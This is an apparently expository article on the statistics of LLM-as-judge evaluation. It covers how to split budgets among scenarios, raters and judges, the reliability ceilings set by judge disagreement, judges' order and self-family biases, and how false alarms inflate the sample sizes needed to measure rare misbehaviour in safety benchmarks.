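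With a budget of 1,000 ratings, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100 when the group of raters stayed the same, so the best number of conversations fell from 25 to 10. This held for mean absolute error and for another metric that compares distributions. Because 100 was the largest number of raters tested, the true optimum may be higher.

The best number of raters per conversation rises when the same people rate everything, because that number is then also the size of the whole panel. If the same 40 people rate every conversation, adding conversations doesn't average out their personal habits, just as adding scenarios doesn't shrink the system-by-judge term in V. Drawing new raters for each conversation brings in many more people for the same money, as happened on a smaller scale when Riley and colleagues' raters divided the documents among themselves.

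Ignoring this dependence makes a study look more powerful than it is. When the researchers randomly altered 20% of the weaker system's responses, a comparison by majority vote reached significance at 25,000 ratings with new raters for each conversation, but not at any budget up to 50,000 with the same raters throughout. The rule that majority votes need few raters also didn't always hold. With 30% of responses altered, the best number of raters for accuracy on DICES was 40 under both ways of drawing raters, compared with one in the earlier simulator.

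### Messing's safety and exam data

Messing applied the same method to a safety benchmark that needs judges and to an exam that doesn't. For the safety benchmark, Grok 4.1 Fast, DeepSeek Chat v3.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 each responded to 36 AILuminate prompts. Dropping three refusals left 141 responses. Three judges scored them using five wordings of the instructions, with eight repeats.

Judge-related terms accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score, including 12% from judges reacting differently to the wording. Differences between the responses accounted for 21%. The wording had almost no effect shared by all judges.

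Messing calculated the standard error of 360 possible designs to find out whether moving money from responses to judges would remove most of the error, as these shares might suggest.

| Design | Cost relative to the original | Reduction in standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 141 responses, one judge, one wording (original) | 1 | – |
| Fewer responses, more varied judges | 1 | 9% |
| 141 responses, three judges, three wordings | 9 | 49% |
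| 141 responses, three judges, five wordings, eight repeats | 120 | About 5% more than the previous design |

The gain from adding judges is small when the number of calls is fixed, because each added judge leaves fewer calls for other responses. If three judges score everything, 141 calls cover only 47 responses, so the error from the choice of responses grows as the error from the judges shrinks. The large gain came from using more judges and more responses together, which took nine times as many calls. That would cut the standard error by 67% if every call reduced every source of error, but the actual reduction was smaller because three judges are too few to shrink the judges' share of the error that far.

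Messing's budget includes only the cost of the calls. A team that must also write its scenarios and run the system would save more by dropping some scenarios, so it could gain more than 9% by moving money to judges. If each judge needed expensive validation, the gain could disappear. The figures apply to the average safety score, not to differences between systems, because Messing's model has no system-by-judge term. MLCommons, which publishes AILuminate, funded the work.

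Messing compared three ways of using the same number of calls on a pool of 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The first asked each question three times. The second asked as many different questions as possible, once each. The third used a pilot of 30 questions to decide how to use the remaining calls. It asked new questions until none were left, then repeated questions in different wordings.

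The first method's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times that of the pilot-guided method, depending on the budget. Two thirds of the first method's calls repeated a question the system had already answered, and these repeats added hardly any information. The second method did well until it ran out of questions, after which its error stopped falling. At large budgets, its error was about twice that of the pilot-guided method. Most of the variance came from the questions, so the pilot correctly prioritized new questions over the other wordings, which were worth testing only after the questions ran out.

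One badly designed wording could have reversed this advice. Messing tried a fifth version of the MMLU instructions that did not tell the system to answer with a letter, and many answers were cut off before the system gave one. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to wording from under 3% to 70%. Messing excluded that version because it changed the answer format. A team should read a sample of its pilot's answers before trusting the variance components.

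Averaging over judges and wordings also brought scores closer to human opinion on a third dataset, which contained 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two replies. When judges rated each reply from 1 to 5, a single judge with one wording agreed with the human vote in 67.0% of matches with a winner. Averaging three judges and five wordings raised this to 72.5%. When judges chose between the two replies directly, the same averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%. The averaged scores needed 15 times as many calls, so these comparisons don't hold the budget fixed.

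The Arena data also show that adding only matches can make the results less reliable. With one judge and one wording, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and wordings only 78% of the time when the sample had 2,000 matches. With 100 matches, it contained that average more often because the interval was wider.

### More ratings for the noisiest rollouts

All the designs so far give every item the same number of ratings. The alternative in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* is to give more ratings to rollouts on which the judge is less consistent. At each step, the next rating goes to the rollout with the largest value of

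variance of its ratings / number of ratings so far

This is the squared standard error of that rollout's average score. If the variances are known, the rule ends up giving each rollout a number of ratings proportional to its variance. In practice, the team must estimate the variances, so it first rates every rollout equally often. It then applies the rule with deliberately high variance estimates, so that it doesn't stop rating a rollout too early because a few scores match.

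The researchers tested the rule on 1,000 replies from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings of AI responses. They collected 30 ratings of each reply from each of two small judge models on four qualities, such as helpfulness, and simulated further ratings by drawing from these. They measured success by the largest error in any reply's average score. For helpfulness with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, dividing 50,000 ratings equally among the replies gave a largest error of 0.41 points. With the same number of ratings, the adaptive rule reduced it to 0.27, slightly better than the 0.29 that equal division achieved with 100,000.

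The paper concludes that the method needs about half as many ratings for a similar error, but this held in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, 50,000 adaptive ratings were less accurate than 100,000 equally divided ones. The method also used about 20 ratings per reply before it began to adapt, far more than most safety evaluations would have the budget for. With a poor choice of the setting that controls how cautious its estimates are, it did no better than equal division at 50,000 ratings.

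The rule targets the largest error of any single score, so it does little to make the average score more accurate. Suppose an evaluation has money for 1,000 ratings and 100 rollouts whose true scores have a variance of 1. The judge's repeated ratings of a rollout have a standard deviation of 0.2 for 80 of the rollouts and 1 for the other 20.

| Ratings in proportion to | Ratings per steady rollout | Ratings per noisy rollout | Largest standard error of one rollout's score | Standard error of the average from rating noise | Total standard error of the average |
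|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal numbers) | 10 | 10 | 0.32 | 0.015 | 0.101 |
| Variance, approximately | 2 | 42 | 0.15 | 0.014 | 0.101 |
| Standard deviation, approximately | 6 | 26 | 0.20 | 0.011 | 0.101 |

Allocating by variance halves the largest error of any one score but barely reduces the error of the average. Even allocating by standard deviation, the best rule for the average, makes no visible difference to the total error, nearly all of which comes from having only 100 rollouts. The adaptive rule is useful when individual scores matter, such as when a team wants to pick the worst transcripts for human review. A team that only needs the overall average is better off spending the money on new scenarios.

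*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* extends the method to several judges with different prices. For each rollout, the judge with the lowest product of price and rating variance should supply all the ratings. For example, a cheap judge might score the routine refusals and an expensive one the long agent transcripts. Spending on each rollout should be proportional to that product if the goal is to limit the largest error, or to its square root if the goal is to minimize the sum of squared errors. At equal prices, the square-root rule is the same as the standard-deviation rule in the table.

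The method assumes that every judge's ratings of a rollout average out to the same true score. When judges have different biases, choosing by variance can cause large errors, because a judge that consistently gives the same wrong score has almost no variance and so looks like the best use of the budget. In a test with three judges on HelpSteer2, the error leveled off above zero as the budget grew. The researchers suggest that the judges' average scores may have differed from the consensus used as the truth.

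## Disagreement between judges that more scenarios do not remove

Adding scenarios shrinks every part of V except the system-by-judge term, which reflects judges' favouritism towards particular systems. Researchers have measured this term on several benchmarks and tried ways of reducing it that cost less than adding judges.

### The most reliable result that one judge can give

With one judge, V falls towards the system-by-judge variance as scenarios are added, but never below it. This sets a ceiling on the generalizability coefficient, the counterpart to reliability:

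ceiling = system variance / (system variance + system-by-judge variance)

In the earlier worked example, the system-by-scenario component was 0.10, the system-by-judge component was 0.002 and the residual was 0.10. Suppose the systems' true scores have a variance of 0.008. One judge can reach a reliability of at most 0.008 / 0.010, or 0.80, however many scenarios it scores. Using two judges halves the system-by-judge term and raises the maximum to 0.89.

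The number of scenarios that one judge needs for a target reliability R, when the ceiling is C, is

n = (system-by-scenario + residual) / (system variance × (1/R − 1/C))

As R approaches C, the difference between 1/R and 1/C shrinks to zero, so n grows without limit.

| Target reliability | Scenarios with one judge | Scenarios with two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 140 | 62 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 90 |
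| 0.78 | 780 | 120 |
| 0.79 | 1,580 | 134 |
| 0.80 | Impossible | 150 |

Psychologists face the same limit when they show a small set of words or pictures to many participants. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments* shows that as participants are added, the chance of detecting a real effect usually levels off below 100%, at a maximum that depends on the words or pictures and can be low. In the worked example, a team with one judge would detect a true difference of 0.10 points at most about 35% of the time, however many scenarios it ran.

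A team with only one judge can't see this limit in its data, because the judge's favouritism counts as real variation between systems. With 500 scenarios, the team would calculate a reliability of 0.96, although the true figure for the wider pool of judges is 0.77. *CASMA Research Report 51* (2022) warns of this problem in exams that use one automated scoring engine as the only rater.

### Ceilings measured in 350,000 judgments

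Anand measured the ceiling with about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models, ranging from 2024 models to current ones, each with three different prompts. Nine judges used the same general rubric to rate each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The scenarios came from three tests of open-ended requests (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and from a set that Anand built.

Six of the judges were current models, three from each of two companies. Anand added the other three to see how much the choice of judges matters. One was deliberately weak, one was an older model of the kind that published studies often used, and one was a copy of another judge, reached through a different provider.

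| Scenario set | Ceiling with all nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 (pool of nine) | Judges needed for 0.80 (pool of six) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's own set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 scenarios and three ratings from each judge. No scenario set reached 0.80, a common standard for reliability, with all nine judges in the pool, but three of the four passed it with the six current judges. The 95% intervals for MT-Bench (0.68 to 0.87) and AlpacaEval 2 (0.71 to 0.90) both include 0.80, so either set could be above or below the standard.

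Removing only the weak judge raised MT-Bench's ceiling from 0.600 to 0.691, while removing only the older model raised it to 0.649. Anand treats the result from the six current judges as the main one because nobody would choose the other three today. The lower figures still matter to a team comparing its results with scores from older judges.

The ceiling also depends on which systems are compared. Over half of the variance between systems on MT-Bench came from giving the same model different prompts. When Anand counted each model as one system, the ceiling with nine judges fell from 0.600 to 0.404. Among ten current frontier models, real differences between models made up 2.8% of the variance in MT-Bench scores, compared with 4.5% across all the systems.

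Adding judges reduced the system-by-judge variance about as much as the theory predicts. Anand grouped the judges at random into pairs and triples, treated each group's average as one judge, and found that the variance was between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. When only ratings cost money, the best use of 120 ratings per system on MT-Bench was four judges and 30 scenarios. With 1,080 ratings, it was ten judges and 108 scenarios. One rating from each judge per scenario was best at every budget, and the best number of judges grew with the budget, as the formula for k² predicts.

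The problem also affects human raters. For SummEval, an older dataset of news summaries, Anand's estimates imply a reliability ceiling of 0.88 to 0.93 for a single language-model judge, 0.75 for an expert and 0.60 for a crowd worker. These estimates cover only one aspect of summary quality and may be too favorable to the models. Higher reliability also doesn't guarantee more accurate scores. Moving from one judge and ten summaries to nine judges and 50 summaries raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71.

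### Twelve wordings for one safety judge

Anand's scenarios mostly test general helpfulness. In safety testing, even changing the judge's instructions can affect some systems much more than others. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under twelve versions of the instructions, all with the same definition of harm.

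DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the wording, while GPT-4.1's stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. Because the wording affects some systems more than others, the error does not cancel when a team compares them. GLM-5 had a higher harmful rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and a lower rate under another (15.0% against 16.8%). The largest differences persisted across wordings, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all twelve.

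Zhang's published rates imply a ceiling of about 0.85 for a judge with one wording drawn from this set, which is high only because the six models differ so much. But the same rates imply that the MDE could not fall below about 14 percentage points, however many requests the team used. This minimum is an average, and it would be lower for two systems that both rarely give harmful answers, because most wordings barely change their rates.

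### Rubrics, reference answers and pairwise comparison

Changing what the judge has to do can raise the ceiling without adding judges. Anand scored the same MT-Bench prompts again with that benchmark's own instructions, its scale from 1 to 10, and its reference answers for mathematics, reasoning and coding. On the 38 systems, 33 prompts and eight judges that both methods had in common, the results were:

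| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance due to real differences between systems | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Ceiling with one judge | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for 0.80 with 30 scenarios | 18 | 3 |

This change saves far more than any reallocation of the budget in the earlier examples. It needs no extra calls, but longer prompts can cause problems. One judge returned empty answers so often that Anand had to drop it. The experiment changed the instructions, the scale and the reference answers together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. A safety team could run a similar test in its pilot, for example by giving judges a description of a safe response to each scenario.

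The same data show why a scenario count means little when the target reliability is near the ceiling. With MT-Bench's own method, one judge needs 77 scenarios to reach a reliability of 0.75 and 209 to reach 0.78. Before Anand matched the two sets of data, the estimated ceiling was 0.804, and one judge could reach 0.80 with 860 scenarios. After matching, the estimated ceiling was 0.798, so one judge could not reach 0.80 with any number of scenarios. A change of 0.006 in an uncertain estimate therefore determined whether one judge could reach the target at all. With three judges, 30 scenarios are enough to reach 0.80 under either estimate.

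Asking which of two responses is better raised the ceiling further. When Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 scenarios, the ceiling was 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). Without the 2023 models, which had made the systems easier to tell apart, it was still between 0.954 and 0.974. One likely reason is that judges who disagree about whether a response deserves a 3 or a 4 can still agree that it is better than another.

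Anand slightly overstates the case in concluding that the low ceiling is a property of scoring responses one at a time. The six current judges reached 0.93 on the best scenario set without making any comparisons, which is above the single-response ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798 that Anand compares with the pairwise result. Without the 2023 models, the lowest plausible value for the pairwise method is 0.82. A team with good judges and well-chosen scenarios may therefore gain much less from switching to pairwise comparison.

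Pairwise comparison also introduces error from the order of the responses. The same system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first, which is more than the typical improvement of 7.0 points that Anand found in published papers. This advantage varied between systems and reached 25 points for one of them, so it doesn't cancel even if every system goes first. Running each comparison in both orders remedies this but doubles the number of calls.

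Weaker judges can be much more sensitive to the order of responses. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of older open-weight (downloadable) models compare responses from the same families in both orders. Swapping the responses changed the winner in 55% of cases overall and in 79% for the Gemma judge. They scored these cases as ties, which removes the effect of order but also discards any real preference. Even then, each family received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from its own judge than from the others. The near-perfect ceiling in Anand's experiment may therefore not hold for other pairwise judges.

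A team also can't learn from comparisons how often a system misbehaves. Comparisons can show that one system's responses are usually less harmful than another's, but both systems might be safe or both dangerous.

### Scenarios chosen because systems differ on them

The ceiling also rises if the real differences between systems grow relative to the judges' disagreements. Exam designers have long achieved this by dropping questions that strong and weak students answer equally well. Anand did the same for the fourth scenario set.

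Anand started with 71 candidate scenarios, such as requests based on a false premise and tasks with several conflicting constraints. Five systems responded to each scenario, and a single judge rated each response twice, for about 700 ratings in total. Anand kept the 38 scenarios on which the variance between systems was at least 1.0 on the scale from 0 to 5, and used 30 of them in the main study.

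The variance between systems was 0.456 on these scenarios and 0.044 on MT-Bench. The system-by-judge variance rose only about fivefold, so the ceiling was higher. Screening also raised the system-by-scenario variance, from 0.286 to 0.474, because systems often rank in different orders on the scenarios that separate them. With nine judges, the screened set still had a lower ceiling than Arena-Hard, which Anand had not screened.

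Selecting scenarios by their scores could build in the preferences of the judge that did the screening, so Anand used a screening model that was not on the main panel. Compared with MT-Bench, the screened set raised the share of variance due to real differences 3.2-fold for judges from OpenAI, which made the screening model, and 3.8-fold for judges from Anthropic. If the screening had captured one model's preferences, OpenAI's judges should have shown the larger gain.

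Screening did not help separate the best systems. Real differences among ten current frontier models made up only 1.9% of the variance on the screened set, less than on MT-Bench. On Arena-Hard, they made up 15.7%. A team that wants to compare similar systems should therefore screen its scenarios with similar systems.

Screening also makes a suite unsuitable for estimating how often a system misbehaves. It removes scenarios in which all systems behave well or all behave badly, so the misbehavior rate on the remaining scenarios can be far from the rate in the original population. Dropping scenarios that all current systems pass is also risky for a safety team because a future system might fail them. The team could keep the full suite for estimating rates and use the screened part only to compare systems.

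### Rotating the judges

A team that already has several judges can get much of the benefit of the whole panel while scoring each rollout only once. *CyclicJudge*, by Zhu and colleagues, describes a method that gives each rollout to one judge and moves to the next judge for the next rollout. Every judge scores an equal share, so the judges' strictness and leniency cancel out in the average.

Suppose a team has n scenarios, a panel of K judges and money for B ratings per scenario. The choice of scenarios adds the same amount to the variance of one system's average in every case. The rest of the variance is as follows.

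| Method | Variance | Standard error for Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench | How often the wrong model came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge scores everything | judge + (rollout + residual) / (nB) | 0.98 | 51% |
| A random judge for each rollout | (judge + rollout + residual) / (nB) | 0.08 | 33% |
| All K judges score each rollout | (K × rollout + residual) / (nB) | 0.08 | 27% |
| The judges take turns | (rollout + residual) / (nB) | 0.07 | 20% |

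If one judge gives all the ratings, the result includes that judge's full offset from the panel's average. Assigning judges at random turns the offsets into noise that shrinks as ratings are added. Having every judge rate each rollout removes the offsets, but the same money then pays for only B/K rollouts per scenario, so chance variation in the system's behaviour averages out less. Rotating the judges across rollouts also removes the offsets, and still uses a new rollout for every rating.

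The last two columns use five judges and five ratings per question for MT-Bench's 80 questions. For each method, Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 small evaluations from their full data and checked whether the top-ranked model matched the full panel's choice. With 50 ratings per question, rotation picked the wrong model in 0.2% of cases, while a single judge still picked the wrong one about half the time.

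Picking the wrong winner usually made little difference, because the panel's top two models scored 8.75 and 8.72 out of 10. A pick counted as wrong if it differed from the average of five judges, and those judges were the same five models being ranked. On MindEval, the mental-health test, a single judge picked the wrong model in 20% of cases. With five ratings per scenario, all three methods that used several judges always picked the right one. Most of the benefit on MindEval came from using several judges, rather than from the choice of method.

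Rotation works even with one rating per scenario, because the judges can take turns across scenarios. The team should shuffle the scenarios first, so that one judge doesn't receive all the questions on the same subject. To compare systems, it should also use the same judge for every system on a given scenario. Even with rotation, judges' reactions to particular scenarios remain part of the residual in a single system's score, and their effect shrinks only as the number of ratings grows.

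Zhu and colleagues also report that judge offsets made up over 94% of the variance of a benchmark score when one judge rated one rollout per scenario. That figure is for one system's absolute score and includes general leniency, which cancels when systems are compared. In their published MT-Bench averages, about 61% of the variance between judges was leniency towards all five models, and the other 39% depended on the model.

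That 39% is enough to set a low ceiling. The same averages imply a single-judge ceiling of about 0.57 on MT-Bench and 0.74 on MindEval. Five models are too few for precise estimates, but the MT-Bench figure is close to the 0.600 that Anand found with nine judges and 42 systems.

### When a single judge may be enough

A team can remove the ceiling by making one named judge part of the score's definition, but the conclusion then holds only for that judge and its exact instructions.

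A team also can't measure a judge's leniency once and correct for it everywhere. Gemini 3 Flash was the most lenient of the five judges on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

A stronger argument for using one judge is that similar systems may benefit equally from its favouritism. A judge that likes confident prose will like it in both this month's and last month's version of a model. If r is the correlation between a judge's bias towards one system and its bias towards the other, the judge adds

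2 × system-by-judge variance × (1 − r)

to the variance of the difference. In the worked example, the MDE with one judge could not fall below 0.18 points. If r is 0.9, this limit drops to 0.06.

Zhu and colleagues' averages support this argument. Across all ten pairs of models on MT-Bench, the judges' estimates of the gap between two models had an average variance of 0.65. For the three pairs among Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average was only 0.08. The lowest possible MDE with one judge would therefore be about 0.8 points for a pair of these three models, compared with 2.3 for a typical pair.

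However, similar systems also differ less in quality. The panel's average scores for the three models were within 0.14 points of each other, so one judge still could not rank them reliably. Anand found the same problem among the ten best systems, where neighbours in the ranking differed by only about 0.01 points. One judge would put two neighbours in the wrong order 45 to 49% of the time, and three judges would do little better.

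A single judge is most defensible when a developer compares two versions of one model and cares only about fairly large changes. The developer can check this by having several judges score both versions in a pilot. If the gap between the versions is nearly the same for every judge, one of them is enough for later comparisons of this kind.

### Choosing the pool of judges

A team that wants a conclusion to hold for other judges must decide which ones. In an example from Brennan, the pool of essay raters is all college instructors with a PhD in English. For an AI evaluation, the pool could be current models from several companies that follow the team's rubric and agree reasonably well with human raters.

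The most obvious judges to exclude are those related to a system under test, but *Who Judges Matters* shows that favouritism towards a judge's own model family is easy to mismeasure. A Qwen judge might prefer Qwen's responses simply because they are better. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen seemed strongly biased (16 percentage points) and Yi not at all, but these figures mostly reflected which models gave better responses. When they instead compared how different judges treated the same family, the bias was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi.

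Familiarity may explain much of judges' bias toward their own model family, because judges find text from that family easier to predict. Allowing for this reduced the estimated bias by 61% in one study, although that doesn't prove that familiarity caused it. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families while Llama and Mistral judges did not, so a team should measure the bias for the judges it plans to use.

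Excluding related judges will leave most of the system-by-judge term in place. In Anand's data, judges' preference for their own responses explained less than 5% of the term. The rest came from other differences in what judges reward, and only more judges, a better method or better scenarios can reduce that part.

Judges from one company often share training data and methods, so their preferences may not be independent, as the formula for V assumes. If the preferences of any two judges correlate at ρ, the system-by-judge term becomes

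system-by-judge variance × (1 + (k − 1) × ρ) / k

In the example from the budget calculations, 14 judges and 416 scenarios gave an MDE of 0.08 points. If all 14 judges came from one company and ρ were 0.3, they would provide only about as much information as three independent judges, and the MDE for a conclusion about judges in general would be 0.12 points.

Several results suggest that judges from the same company resemble one another. Anand tested five open-weight judges and found 2.2 times as much disagreement between model families as within them. Adding a copy of the same judge from another provider added at most 5% as much disagreement as there was between different current models. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested how often 25 judges, seven of them from one company, changed their verdicts when the instructions were reworded. Treating companies instead of judges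 as independent made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times as large, and two of the four main findings no longer held.

Using judges from different companies may not be enough to make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, checked judges' choices between pairs of responses against trusted labels. The errors of frontier judges from different companies correlated at 0.42, about the same as those of three Gemini models (0.40). The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges correlated at only 0.07. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that nine judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent judges when judging whether one sentence follows from another.

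These studies measured judges' errors on individual items, not favouritism towards systems. A misreading shared by all judges can affect two systems equally and cancel out when the systems are compared. The two independent votes in Kohli's study are therefore not an estimate of the effective number of judges in a comparison. A team can estimate that number from its own pilot by checking whether judges that favour the same system tend to come from the same company or have similar ability.

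Adding weak judges for variety can also lower accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small judges to six frontier ones, the effective number of independent judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on the same general test, a majority vote of three frontier judges was more accurate than a vote of all eleven (93.3% against 91.5%). On a set of safety comparisons, though, the larger panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

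Messing recommends running a small pilot with a wide range of plausible judges and comparing their average scores with each other and, where possible, with human labels. The team should write down its rules for excluding judges before it sees how the exclusions affect the result. Awuni and colleagues dropped Falcon 40B under such a rule because it declared a tie in 88.5% of comparisons.

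## Pass/fail verdicts: how false alarms and misses raise the sample size needed

A pass/fail judge can err by flagging a harmless rollout (a false alarm) or by passing a harmful one (a miss). False alarms always raise the measured rate of misbehaviour, and if misbehaviour is rare, they can easily outnumber the real cases because almost every rollout is harmless.

### From the true rate to the observed rate

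Let p be the share of rollouts in which a system really misbehaves. The judge correctly flags a share of these equal to its sensitivity. It wrongly flags a share of the others equal to 1 − specificity, which is its false-alarm rate. Therefore

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

If a system misbehaves in 1% of rollouts, a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 correctly flags 0.90% of all rollouts and wrongly flags 2.97%. The observed rate is 3.87%, nearly four times the true rate, and 77% of the flags are false.

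False alarms and misses cancel at one true rate, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* derives as the false-alarm rate divided by the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates. For the judge in the example, it is 0.03/0.13, or 23%. The judge overstates any lower rate and understates any higher one.

Rearranging the formula shows what happens in a comparison:

observed rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

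If the judge errs equally often on two systems, the first term is the same for both and cancels when the team subtracts one rate from the other. This leaves

observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

In the example, the judge's errors shrink every true difference to 0.87 times its size. This factor is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless rollouts equally often.

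Equal errors can't create a difference between two equally safe systems, because the factor multiplies a true difference of zero. They lower the chance of detecting a real difference but are not expected to produce more false findings, as *Effects of Non-Differential Exposure Misclassification on False Conclusions in Hypothesis-Generating Studies* notes for epidemiology. The shrinkage is more dangerous when a team wants to show that a new model is no worse than the old one. If the team will accept an increase of up to 2 points, a judge with a factor of 0.5 would make a 3-point increase look like 1.5 points, which is within the limit. *Imprecision in tuberculosis infection outcomes* examines the same problem in simulated vaccine trials, where imperfect infection tests can make it too easy to declare a new vaccine "non-inferior".

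### Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a change in training has halved a 1% rate of misbehaviour. If q₁ and q₂ are the observed rates before and after the change, an 80% chance of a significant result requires

scenarios per system = 2.8² × (q₁ × (1 − q₁) + q₂ × (1 − q₂)) / (q₁ − q₂)²

With a perfect judge, the observed rates are 1% and 0.5%, and the developer needs about 4,670 scenarios for each version. With the judge from the example, the observed rates are 3.87% and 3.44%, and the number rises to about 29,000.

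Only a small part of this sixfold increase comes from the smaller difference, which multiplies the number of scenarios needed by 1/0.87², or 1.3. The rest comes from the false alarms, which add chance variation to both observed rates and multiply the number by another 4.7.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Scenarios per system, 1% against 0.5% | Scenarios per system, 30% against 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
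| 1.00 | 1.00 | 4,670 | 118 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 29,000 | 157 |
| 1.00 | 0.97 | 24,000 | 134 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 13,000 | 142 |
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 6,000 | 136 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 5,200 | 135 |

These figures are for unpaired comparisons, and pairing can lower them.

For the rare behaviour, eliminating every miss saves 5,000 scenarios, while eliminating every false alarm saves nearly 24,000. *Assessment of the required performance*, a study of tests for intestinal worms, found the same asymmetry. A survey needed 301 people when sensitivity and specificity were both 96%. Perfect sensitivity would have reduced this to 285, and perfect specificity to 209.

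False alarms increase the required sample size more when the behaviour is rarer. With a perfect judge, detecting a halving of the behaviour's rate p takes about 47/p scenarios per system, so a behaviour ten times rarer needs ten times as many. With a fixed false-alarm rate well above p, it needs almost a hundred times as many. To detect a fall from 0.1% to 0.05%, a perfect judge needs about 47,000 scenarios per system and the judge from the example needs 2.5 million. Even without judge errors, such tests need large samples. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates that telling whether training a model on secure code had made its rare failures rarer would take a few hundred thousand rollouts.

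False alarms also make relative changes look smaller. In the example, misbehaviour fell by half, but the observed rate fell by only 11%. *Replicate Testing of Clinical Endpoints Can Prevent No-Go Decisions for Beneficial Vaccines* (Rosenbloom, Dudášová and colleagues, 2023) describes a vaccine that prevents every infection in a trial where 2% of unvaccinated people catch the disease. A test with a 1% false-positive rate would make the vaccine look only 67% effective.

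A judge can have high accuracy and still be almost useless for rare behaviour. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) compared an automatic safety grader with human labels on 5,000 decisions about whether a response was harmful in a particular way. People found harm in 146 cases. The grader missed 76 of these and raised 233 false alarms, so it reported a rate of 6.1% when the true rate was 2.9%. It was right about whether harm was present in 94% of decisions, but a grader that never flagged anything would have been right in 97%. These counts imply a sensitivity of 0.48, a specificity of 0.95 and a shrinkage factor of 0.43. If the decisions were independent, detecting a halving of the 2.9% rate would take about 21,000 decisions per system with this grader, compared with 1,600 with a perfect one.

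### When the behaviour is common

At a 30% base rate, judge errors matter much less. Detecting a fall from 30% to 15% takes 157 scenarios per system with the judge from the example and 118 with a perfect judge. The false alarms add little because 3% is small compared with 30%.

Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, used a text classifier in a clinical trial to find out whether doctors had discussed the goals of care with seriously ill patients. They expected such discussions for 33.5% of patients in the control group. With perfect scoring, 2,512 patients would have been enough to detect a difference of 5.4 percentage points. The classifier's sensitivity of 82.5% and specificity of 89.2% raised the detectable difference to 7.6 points. Detecting a 5.4-point difference with this classifier would have taken about twice as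 many patients, although it had more than three times as many false alarms as the judge in the example.

A team can therefore estimate how much it would gain from better scoring by comparing the false-alarm rate with the true rate of misbehaviour. In the table, eliminating false alarms reduces the number of scenarios needed by about 14% when the false-alarm rate is a tenth of the higher true rate, by 60% when both rates are 1%, and by 82% when the false-alarm rate is three times the true rate. Misses have a smaller effect. A judge that raises no false alarms but misses a tenth of real cases requires only 11 to 15% more scenarios than a perfect judge.

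This comparison also determines how much a team should pay for a better judge. Suppose a scenario costs $1 to write and run, and a rating from the judge in the example costs $0.10. A judge with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 0.99 is worth up to $1.47 per rating when the behaviour has a 1% base rate, and about $0.21 when the base rate is 30%.

Teams that monitor rare harms in deployed products follow similar rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. At a true rate of 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. They therefore write the judge's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. They also suggest correcting the published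 rate once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the published rate. This correction removes bias but doesn't restore the lost precision, because it enlarges the standard error along with the difference.

### Errors that differ between systems

All these sample sizes assume that the judge errs equally often on both systems. If it does not, the first term of the observed rate no longer cancels when the two systems' rates are subtracted. The leftover difference is the pass/fail version of the system-by-judge interaction, and adding scenarios does not reduce it.

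Suppose two systems both misbehave in 1% of rollouts and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 for both. Its specificity is 0.97 for system A, which often discusses dangerous subjects while refusing to help, and 0.98 for system B, which refuses briefly. The judge would therefore flag 3.9% of A's rollouts and 2.9% of B's. This false difference would be statistically significant about 23% of the time with 1,000 scenarios per system, and almost every time with 29,000.

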